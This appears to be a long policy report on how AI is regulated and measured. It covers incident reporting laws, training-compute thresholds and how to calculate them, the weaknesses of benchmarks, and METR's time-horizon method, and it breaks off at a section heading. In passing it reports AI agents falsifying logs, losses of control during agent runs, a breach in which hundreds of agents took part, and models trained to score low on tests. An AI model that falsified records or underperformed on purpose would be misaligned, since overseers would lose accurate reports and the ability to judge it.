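Legal exposure may also discourage developers from reporting. OpenAI gave Bonta's office a number that became a prominent part of his lawsuit. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests safe harbors, which protect companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also proposes that developers pay a sum in advance and recover it in stages by taking part in good faith. Kara recommends piloting safe harbors to encourage early and candid reports.

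A safe harbor that covered the underlying conduct would let a careless company escape responsibility by reporting it. Protecting only the report would be safer, since victims could still sue using other evidence. Fines for not reporting are unlikely to be enough by themselves, because a developer that expects a report to lead to a large lawsuit may find the fine cheaper. New York's penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, and it applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

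The last objection is that companies will treat reporting as a formality. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an association of frontier developers, distinguishes formal incident reporting from voluntary information sharing, in which a company might brief an agency on early findings and both sides settle what is useful to share. Companies may say less in those conversations once reporting is mandatory and lawyers review every sentence. But the industry has an interest in favoring voluntary sharing, and in 2026 voluntary disclosure left California's attorney general to discover that most of the incidents OpenAI had recorded were not public.

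### What a report should contain

California and New York require their forms to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the model was in internal use. A company could complete such a form in a few lines. The EU Code requires a company to report the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the company's response, and its recommendations to the authorities. The company must also provide a root-cause analysis, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed. It must describe patterns found in monitoring, which may include data on near misses. Most of this is due in the first report. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

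Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of CSET also worked on standard contents for mandatory reports in CSET (2025), which follows their *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024). Kara recommends that regulators specify which data developers must preserve. They have to do this before standardizing reports, because a report can't recover logs that a company has deleted or that its agents have falsified.

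None of the forms requires developers to report exposure, such as the number of agent runs. Eighty losses of control in 10,000 agent runs would be alarming, while 80 in 100 million might show that the safeguards mostly work. Developers could report the number of runs much more easily than carmakers can report mileage, because the runs happen on computers that the developers control or rent.

A total also needs a rule for what counts as one incident. The Hugging Face breach could be counted as one incident, 700 (one for each agent that took part) or 17,600. The Code lets companies combine similar incidents that occur close together into a single report, which saves paperwork but means there can be fewer reports than incidents. Different grouping could explain part of the gap between OpenAI's 27 public incidents and the 80 it described to investigators.

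Incidents that involve several systems make this worse. The Hugging Face breach involved several OpenAI models, OpenAI's faulty test environment and weaknesses in Hugging Face's software. In Anthropic's case, a testing partner had misconfigured the environment and given Claude real internet access. If agents from two developers caused harm together, it could go unreported under California's rules. Harm that a model causes together with other software counts as catastrophic there only if the model contributed materially, and each developer could blame the other. Under the EU Code, both developers would tend to report, since it covers indirect involvement and reasonable suspicion. There could be a third report under Article 73 if a high-risk product had been built on one of the models.

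Kara recommends more reliable agent attribution (ways to tell whose agent did what), which would help victims as well as regulators. Regulators would also need a shared number for each event, like NHTSA's code for crashes, to merge reports from different companies.

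## Training compute as a legal threshold

A company must file the incident reports described in the previous section only if it has trained a large enough model. Lawmakers measure size by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. They chose compute as an indicator of capability, which is what concerns them. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the explanatory text of the EU's AI Act, calls it "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

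Compute has practical advantages over testing the model. Developers reserve chips months in advance, so they can estimate a model's training compute before the model exists. Compute tends to rise with capability, because it reflects both model size and the amount of training data, and models with more of both have generally performed better. Compute is also harder to manipulate. A developer can train a model to score low on a test, but to report low compute it must either falsify its records or train less, which usually produces a worse model.

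### The thresholds in force

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³, as a guide | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data |
| EU AI Act, models "with systemic risk" | 10²⁵ | The above, plus notifying the Commission, testing the model, reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and cybersecurity |
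| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | A transparency report for each new model and incident reports; a published safety framework if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 10²⁶ | Much the same as California |

Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that California's compute total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training that rewards good outputs). New York's law does not cover companies that only build on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The decree implementing South Korea's AI Basic Act also uses 10²⁶ operations. The figure first appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

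New York narrowed its RAISE Act in 2026. The original version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a compute cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output, if the distillation cost more than $5 million (Mondaq). The March amendment replaced these criteria with California's definition (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*). It also switched the test for a "large" developer from compute to revenue (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

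The EU has discussed changing its compute threshold but has not done so. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities. In April 2026, however, the Commission had still not committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The EU amended other parts of the Act in July, and the European Commission's *Article 51*, which includes those amendments, still gives a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

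### How a developer calculates the number

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They describe two methods. For many language models, a developer can work from the architecture:

**C ≈ 6 × P × D**

Training compute is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of training tokens (word fragments). The factor of 6 comes from the operations needed per parameter for each token: about two to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. One of the Commission's examples has 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

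The other method starts from the hardware:

**C = N × L × H × U**

Here N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the share of that speed the chips achieve. The Commission's example is a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At 50% utilisation, the total is about 6.5 × 10²³ operations. The 50% is an assumption, and at 35% the total would be 4.6 × 10²³.

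DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, shows how much the choices in estimating compute matter. DeepSeek's technical report gives 14.8 trillion training tokens and 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token.

| Method | Estimate for DeepSeek-V3 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
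| Architecture, 37 billion active parameters | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Architecture, all 671 billion parameters | 6.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Hardware, 16-bit peak speed, 50% utilisation | 5.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Hardware, 8-bit peak speed, 50% utilisation | 9.9 × 10²⁴ |

The formula assumes that a model uses every parameter each time, so using all 671 billion parameters is a mistake and would put DeepSeek-V3 far above the EU threshold. An outsider could defend any of the other three estimates, which differ by a factor of three. DeepSeek did much of the training in 8-bit arithmetic, which the chips perform twice as fast, and the guidelines count every operation equally regardless of precision. DeepSeek can measure its actual utilisation, but a regulator would need the logs to check its figure.

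### What goes into the total

Under the guidelines, a developer should count all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with several exceptions.

| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other updates to the parameters | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data (training material made by a model) | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
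| Training any existing models whose parameters the developer merges into the new one | Training the larger model used for distillation |
| | Training the separate models that score outputs during reinforcement learning |
| | Research that contributes only lessons for the staff |

If a developer generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts toward the threshold, but none of it counts if the experiment fails and the developer throws everything away. Read literally, the rules also let a developer near the threshold lower its total by publishing its synthetic data.

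Compute that the original developer uses to fine-tune its own model counts toward the model's total for as long as the model exists, so a model can cross the threshold after release. Another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If it cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk. The European Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below the one-third cutoff, according to its *General FAQ*.

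### An estimate on both sides of the threshold

Developers may use any method they like if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. Suppose a developer estimates before training that a model will take 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP:

0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17

The true total could be anywhere from 0.63 × 10²⁵, well under the threshold, to 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is over it. For any estimate between about 0.77 × 10²⁵ and 1.43 × 10²⁵, it is similarly unclear whether the true total exceeds the threshold.

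Under the guidelines, whether a developer must notify the Commission depends on its own compute estimate. A developer that estimates 0.9 × 10²⁵ need not notify, though it must keep monitoring its compute. Another developer planning an identical training run could estimate 1.1 × 10²⁵ in equally good faith and would have to notify within two weeks.

If the 30% margin is a 95% range and the errors are normally distributed, the true total has about a 23% chance of exceeding the threshold. A regulator should then want the developer to notify it if missing a model above the threshold would do more than about 3.3 times as much harm as an unnecessary notification. That condition probably held when the threshold was new, but it is doubtful for a model of this size in late 2026, when many developers have trained much larger ones.

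### Why similar models can have very different totals

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports an Austrian regulator's estimate that training Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, released five months later, used roughly a tenth of that compute and beat Llama on most of the tests in DeepSeek's own report. The EU presumes that Llama poses systemic risk but makes no such presumption about DeepSeek-V3. Moving the threshold would not solve this, because any value between the two totals would still treat these similar models differently, and any value outside that range would misjudge some other pair.

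Distillation widens the gap because the student model benefits from compute that counts only towards its parent. New York's original law addressed this directly, but the 2026 amendment removed the provision. The parent's developer may still have duties, but they do not cover what another company does with the student.

Reinforcement learning after pre-training can change a model greatly with little compute. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in 2025 that turning V3 into R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, took 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of V3's total. On a 2024 American mathematics competition, R1 scored 80% and V3 scored 39%. If another company had done the same work, its compute use would have been far below the EU's one-third threshold.

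Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses when it runs. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's o3 on visual puzzles. Without any change in training compute, the model scored 76% in a low-compute setting and 88% when it used 172 times as much computation to answer.

A compute threshold can still reliably separate a model trained with 10²² FLOP from one trained with 10²⁶, which the smaller model is very unlikely to rival. It is much less reliable for models within a factor of ten of each other, and a growing number of models are now that close. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶. In April 2026, Bertuzzi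 reported that tens of models would pass the EU threshold within months.

The growth matters because the Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission confirms that this level is not fixed. A fixed compute threshold was a fair indicator of it in 2024, when *Training Compute Thresholds* (Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, 2024) placed the frontier at 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, but it becomes less accurate each year that the frontier advances and the threshold stays the same.

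### The defence of compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should use compute to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny, then use other evidence, such as capability tests, to decide what safeguards a model needs. They do not claim that compute measures danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns more explicitly that compute is an even poorer proxy for risk than capability is and should not feed directly into high-stakes decisions. On this view, a developer whose model is flagged unnecessarily has to do some testing.

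Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that existing thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail. She reasoned that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, and that nobody can predict well which abilities will emerge at a given scale. If regulators use thresholds anyway, she wants them to adjust the thresholds over time and combine them with other measures of risk.

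The filter defence answers only part of this criticism. Closer testing can clear a harmless model that the filter catches, but nobody has to test a dangerous model that the filter misses. Hooker's objection is therefore strongest for efficient models below the threshold. For models above it, Heim and Koessler have the stronger argument, provided that the law lets later evidence change the outcome.

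One workable form of Hooker's adjustable threshold would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning estimated that such a rule would capture about 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. It would fit the EU's moving definition much better than a fixed number. But a developer could not be sure in advance whether the rule would cover its model, since a rival might train a larger one in the meantime.

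### Whether the laws treat it as a filter

In the EU, a developer whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations can contest the presumption that the model poses systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it can submit arguments with its notification that the model exceptionally does not present such risk. These can include actual or forecast benchmark results, despite the weaknesses of such scores. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Citing safeguards does not help, because the Commission regards a model that needs them as having systemic risk. The developer's duties continue while the Commission decides.

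The EU threshold therefore works as a filter, but a model that crosses it is subject to the full set of duties by default. Most of those duties are further testing and risk assessment, as Heim and Koessler would want. Cybersecurity and incident reporting apply regardless of test results. The right to rebut can also correct for an outdated threshold, one model at a time, though the burden falls on the companies least likely to be at the frontier.

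For models below the threshold, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it should consider:

- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools
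- reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users, and the number of end users

Several of these are further measures of size, and reach has little to do with capability. But the list would let the Commission designate efficient or distilled models, and missing such models is the main weakness of the compute test. The Commission must first notice the model, however, because under the current rules a developer below the threshold has no general duty to notify it. A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission has also postponed more detailed criteria for designation, according to an internal document described in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

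California's law has no equivalent of either procedure. Whether a model counts as a frontier model depends only on whether its training compute exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP, whatever any test shows. The consequences are lighter, though, since the law mostly requires disclosure. A crude indicator can be good enough for deciding who must publish a document. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes licensing frontier training runs after a risk assessment. Even with that assessment, compute would be a much weaker basis for licensing.

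The California Legislature concedes in the findings of *SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The law provides for regular reviews of its definitions, but the state cannot bring such a model under its rules until legislators change those definitions.

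## Benchmark scores as evidence of capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. The score comes from testing the model itself, so it is more direct evidence of capability than training compute. But it measures performance only on the questions in the set, and companies and officials usually want to know about much broader abilities.

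In November 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 with a table of scores that gave it 87% for graduate-level reasoning. Anka Reuel, in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, a talk on AI evaluation, used this claim as an example of how far people stretch a score. One reader might conclude that Claude can write a research paper, and another that it can help with high school homework. Getting from the model's answers to conclusions like these takes four inferences:

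| Inference | Conclusion | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The model answered 87% of these questions correctly | Wrong answer keys, leaked answers |
| Generalising | It would score about 87% on similar questions | Too few questions, or an unrepresentative set |
| Interpreting | It reasons at graduate level | Questions that need something other than reasoning, or only part of it |
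| Deciding | A company or regulator should treat it as a model with that ability | A score that does not predict results where they matter |

### How much 198 questions can show

The 87% comes from GPQA, a set of 448 four-option questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to answer by searching the web. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from other fields got 34% right, with free use of the web and an average of over half an hour per question. Specialists in the right field got 65%, and random guessing would give 25%.

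An example question in *GPQA* gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which difference in energy would let a physicist tell them apart. A student who knows that short-lived states have less precisely defined energies can calculate the answer. A model might reach the right answer the same way, by remembering the question from its training data, or by guessing, and it would get the same mark.

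Anthropic used GPQA Diamond, the 198 questions that both checking experts got right and most non-experts got wrong, and averaged five runs. If those questions are a random sample of similar ones, the margin of a 95% confidence interval is

1.96 × √(0.87 × 0.13 ÷ 198) ≈ 0.047

or about 5 points either way. The same score on all 448 questions would have a margin of about 3 points. Repeating the test does not reduce this error, because every run uses the same questions.

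A test with 10,000 questions would cut the margin of error to 0.7 points. It would still measure only how well the model answers multiple-choice science questions of this kind, and adding more of them can't show that they measure reasoning.

Comparing the 87% with the specialists' 65% is also a mistake. The specialists' score is for the wider set, while Diamond includes only questions that both checking experts answered correctly, so those experts necessarily scored 100% on it.

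### Wrong answer keys, leaked answers and full marks

Even expert-written benchmarks can contain many errors. FrontierMath consists of hundreds of original problems that mathematicians wrote and vetted, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reported that Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. If all of those errors had made the stored answer wrong, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly would have scored 58%.

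*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a statistical check to choose suspicious questions for experts to review. Up to 84% of the chosen questions had real flaws. This suggests that benchmark makers could find many mistakes with little effort, although 84% is not an error rate for whole benchmarks.

In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real bugs in open-source software, and automated tests check the fixes. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI abandoned it in February 2026 because it concluded that models had seen some of the problems during training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct fixes. Leaked problems raise scores and faulty tests lower them, so it was hard to tell whether a score was too high or too low.

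Test material can leak into a model's training data, a problem developers call contamination and cannot always rule out. Anthropic warned that contamination may have inflated Opus 4.5's score of 92.77% without tools on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American school mathematics competition. When Anthropic let Claude search the web during Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 hard academic questions, it also checked whether Claude had looked up the answers and marked confirmed cases wrong. These checks had improved since Anthropic tested its earlier models, so the older scores may be too high by comparison.

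A benchmark also loses its value when the best models get nearly everything right. On Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Epoch's corrections to the problems explain only a small part of the rise, because they changed or removed just 19 of the original 50. Each of the 43 remaining problems is worth more than 2 points, so a better model could solve only about one more.

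GPQA Diamond has little room left to separate the top models. In September 2026, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a leaderboard that no longer tests new models, listed its top three at 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. The gap between the top two is about half a question on the 198-question test. The leader misses about nine questions, and *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports that one question probably has the wrong answer in the key.

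### How common the weaknesses are

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. They used keywords to narrow 46,114 articles from six leading conferences to 2,189. A language model then screened out off-topic articles, leaving 522, and 29 experts read those and kept 445. For each benchmark, a reviewer recorded what its makers wanted to measure, where they got the questions, how they scored answers and what they claimed.

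| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Used a definition that is widely agreed | about 41% |
| Took questions only from datasets that were easy to obtain (convenience samples) | 12.3% |
| Used convenience samples for some of the questions | another 27.0% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
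| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures what it claims to | 53.4% |

In the paper, about 22% of the benchmarks had no definition of what they measured, another 37% had a contested one, as with "harmlessness", and the remaining 41% had an uncontested one. The contested definitions made up 47.8% of all the definitions. In its press release, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), the Oxford Internet Institute said instead that around half of the benchmarks aimed to measure abstract ideas without clearly defining them. That is a different problem from having a contested definition, which can still be clear.

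The low share of papers with statistical tests matters most for rankings. If a paper reports that one model beat another by 2 points on 200 questions and gives no margin of error, readers can't tell whether the difference would hold up on a new set of questions.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

- Define the ability precisely, and measure its parts separately.
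- Control for other skills the task needs, such as following a strict answer format.
- Choose questions that represent the whole task.
- State the limits of any reused dataset.
- Test for contamination, and keep some questions private.
- Report margins of error and compare models statistically.
- Study the mistakes models make.
- Explain why the benchmark is a valid measure of the ability.

They give AIME as an example of a bad sample. Students can't use calculators on it, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and a high score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

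Most articles in the review had only one reader. For the 46 that had two, the readers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Even so, reader error is unlikely to explain a figure as low as 16%.

### Whether the questions measure reasoning

Reuel doubts that GPQA is a good indicator of graduate-level reasoning, because it is multiple choice, covers only three subjects and does not necessarily require reasoning. Researchers can test such doubts by comparing how many different benchmarks rank models. Two tests of reasoning should rank models in a similar order, and a test of reasoning and a test of something else should agree less. If all the tests agree equally well, the comparison gives no evidence that the reasoning tests measure anything more than general skill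 at benchmarks.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns (2026) analyzed the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks, from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. The rank correlation between pairs of tasks averaged 0.64 and ranged from 0.11 to 0.93, where 1 means that both tasks rank the models in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

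Kearns then used factor analysis, which psychologists developed to infer abilities from test results. It assumes that

**score on a task = (weight 1 × ability 1) + (weight 2 × ability 2) + … + error**

and works out the abilities and weights from the way scores rise and fall together. The standard version found one dominant ability that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks share. Earlier researchers had called a similar result "artificial general ability". Kearns suspected that it was mostly a stand-in for model size, since it rose with the number of parameters.

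The thesis therefore proposes a version that includes size and replaces the straight-line relationship with an S-shaped curve, because scores cannot fall far below guessing or rise above 100%. In this version, the dominant ability split into two of similar importance (41% and 36%) and a smaller one (14%). One of the two larger abilities mattered most for counting and simple parsing, the other for sarcasm and cause and effect, and the smallest for keeping track of things over many steps.

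Model size may not explain this result. A version with the curve but without the size term found almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve probably accounts for most of the result. That weakens Kearns's conclusion that the general ability only reflected model size. The new model also predicted scores on unseen tasks better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of the gain came from one of the 19 tasks. The method also requires each model's parameter count, which leading developers rarely publish, so a regulator could not yet use it on the models that matter most.

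Freiesleben wants researchers to start with a theory of how reasoning relates to narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence, and to other abilities. In Freiesleben's example, a theory of human intelligence, reasoning should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. The researchers would then build a benchmark for each task, combine the results into ability scores and check whether the scores correlate as predicted.

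When benchmark results don't match a theory of human cognition, it is hard to know whether the tests are bad or the theory doesn't fit AI. For example, some studies suggest that language models score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. In such cases, Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first.

Kearns rejects applying the human theory to AI models because people do not train on leaked exam questions and their abilities do not follow from their size. Some evidence supports this position. Ilić and Gignac, whose 2024 study Kearns builds on, tried to sort benchmark tasks according to the same theory and could not get an acceptable fit.

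Freiesleben accepts that the right theory for AI may be different, but begins with the human one because people who hear that a model can "reason" will think of human reasoning. That is a good reason for officials to use the word carefully, but a weaker reason to expect the human theory to work for AI. Until someone carries out either proposal for leading models, it is safer to say that a model scoring 87% on GPQA Diamond "answers graduate-level science questions well" than that it can "reason".

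### Scores and results outside the test

Freiesleben's approach also requires checking that scores predict performance on the real task they stand in for. Epoch AI did something close to this in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees.

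Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, but on the work tasks Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. No model met Epoch's standard on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. Questions with one short correct answer can hardly reveal these weaknesses.

The comparison covers a single organisation's work, and hand grading depends on the graders' judgement, so the gap might be smaller or reversed elsewhere. But a buyer who had relied on the index would have treated the two models as interchangeable for this work. Testing them on a sample of the buyer's own tasks would give better evidence. METR's time horizons, which estimate the length of tasks AI can complete, are another attempt to measure something closer to real work.

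Safety benchmarks are also limited because much harm depends on how people use a model. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (October 2026), Jiao, Chen and colleagues classified 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children by the failure that most directly caused each one.

| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How an organisation deployed or governed the system | 779 | 59% |
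| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model's own behavior | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

One of the incidents is the suicide of a 14-year-old who had spent months talking to a companion chatbot. A benchmark that checks one reply at a time could miss such a case, because the relationship can do harm even if no single message breaks a rule. In another incident, a school's weapon detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The detector's error was ordinary, but nobody had to confirm the alarm before the police acted.

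The title goes further than the evidence, because Jiao and colleagues did not compare any model's benchmark scores with its incidents and so cannot show that models with good scores caused the harm. They also call their classification of failures provisional, because the two people who did it agreed only moderately. They count 146 cases of over-reliance or misleadingly human-like design as deployment failures, but someone could reasonably blame the model for those. Counting them as model failures would raise the model's share from 15% to 26%, though most of the incidents would still have causes that a test of the model alone does not cover.

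The OECD's monitor supplied 1,143 of the incidents, so the sample shares that database's blind spot for slow, private harm such as emotional dependence.

### Where governments use benchmark scores

The EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks more explicitly than the American state laws do. Article 51 lists benchmarks among the technical methods for judging whether a general-purpose model has the high-impact capabilities that make it a systemic risk. The article does not specify which benchmarks to use or what score is high enough. As Kearns points out, this leaves technical experts to decide what counts as a high-impact capability.

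Benchmark scores can help bring a model under the Act's strictest duties or exempt it from them, but they can do neither under the laws of California and New York.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, includes GPQA in its public library of evaluations and scores it as the percentage of correct answers. The International AI Safety Report and Stanford's AI Index use benchmark results to show governments how fast AI is improving. Companies' safety frameworks rely on tests for dangerous capabilities, which share many of the weaknesses of benchmarks.

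### When a flawed benchmark can still rank models

A benchmark that measures reasoning poorly can still rank models roughly correctly. This matters particularly for the EU AI Act, which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

Good evidence supports this defence. When Epoch corrected FrontierMath, scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* found an accuracy gap of 4.1 points between two ways of getting answers out of models, and the gap became 4.4 points without 140 suspect questions. The average correlation of 0.64 in Kearns's data also means that a model that does well on one task usually does well on others.

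*Lie to Me* (2026) explains that wrong answer keys do little damage to comparisons between models because every model faces the same ones. MMLU, an older multiple-choice test, has wrong keys for about 6.7% of its questions, which lowers every model's score. Strong models lose more marks than weak ones because they give the true answer more often, including on questions where the key is wrong. For example, if a tenth of the keys on a four-option test are wrong, a model that would score 95% with correct keys scores about 86%, and one that would score 70% scores about 64%, assuming their mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. The gap shrinks from 25 points to 22, but the order stays the same.

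The order becomes unreliable in several situations:

- **Uneven contamination.** If one developer's training data contained the questions and another's did not, the error no longer affects both models alike. This made SWE-bench Verified much harder to defend than FrontierMath, whose problems are unpublished.
- **Small gaps.** Two models 3 points apart on GPQA Diamond could easily swap places on another 198 questions.
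- **Saturation.** Near 100%, the order depends on a few questions, some of which may be faulty.
- **A different task.** The correlation of 0.11 in Kearns's data was between spotting plausible sentences about sport and solving a logic puzzle about liars. A ranking on one says almost nothing about the other.

Benchmark scores can still show a trend when models are tested under similar conditions. GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the benchmark came out, and the best models now score about 95%. Chance cannot explain a rise that large, and leaked questions probably account for only part of it. But scores have to level off as they near 100%, so someone who saw only the last year of results might think that AI progress had slowed.

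Benchmarks are good enough to identify models that perform about as well as the leading ones but were trained with too little compute to reach a compute threshold. Low scores are much weaker evidence when a developer uses them to claim that a model above the threshold is harmless, because the developer can choose the tests and benefits if the model does badly on them.

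## METR's estimates of how long a task AI can complete

METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A time in hours is easier to picture than a score of 87% on GPQA Diamond, and the same scale covers models released years apart.

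According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for 12 hours.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's method. METR first collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark automatically. Each task has to be one coherent piece of work, such as debugging a system in which every fix reveals another fault. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one.

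METR then pays skilled contractors to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if two people take 1 hour and 4 hours, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.

Each model attempts every task six times, inside software that lets it run commands and use tools. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the successes and failures:

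**P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b × log₂(t ÷ h)))**

P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and h is the time horizon. The slope, b, sets how quickly success falls each time the length doubles. When t equals h, the logarithm is 0 and P is one half. Setting P to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

**t = h ÷ 2^(1.386 ÷ b)**

Suppose two invented models both have a horizon of 4 hours but different slopes.

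| | Slope 0.6 | Slope 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 1-hour tasks | 77% | 86% |
| Success on 16-hour tasks | 23% | 14% |
| 80% horizon | 48 minutes | 83 minutes |
| 99% horizon | about 1 minute | 7 minutes |

The second model is the better choice for hour-long tasks, although both have the same headline number. The gap between a model's 50% and 80% horizons can be larger in practice. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those figures imply a slope of about 0.4.

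A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from task to task. METR estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Why the intervals have widened

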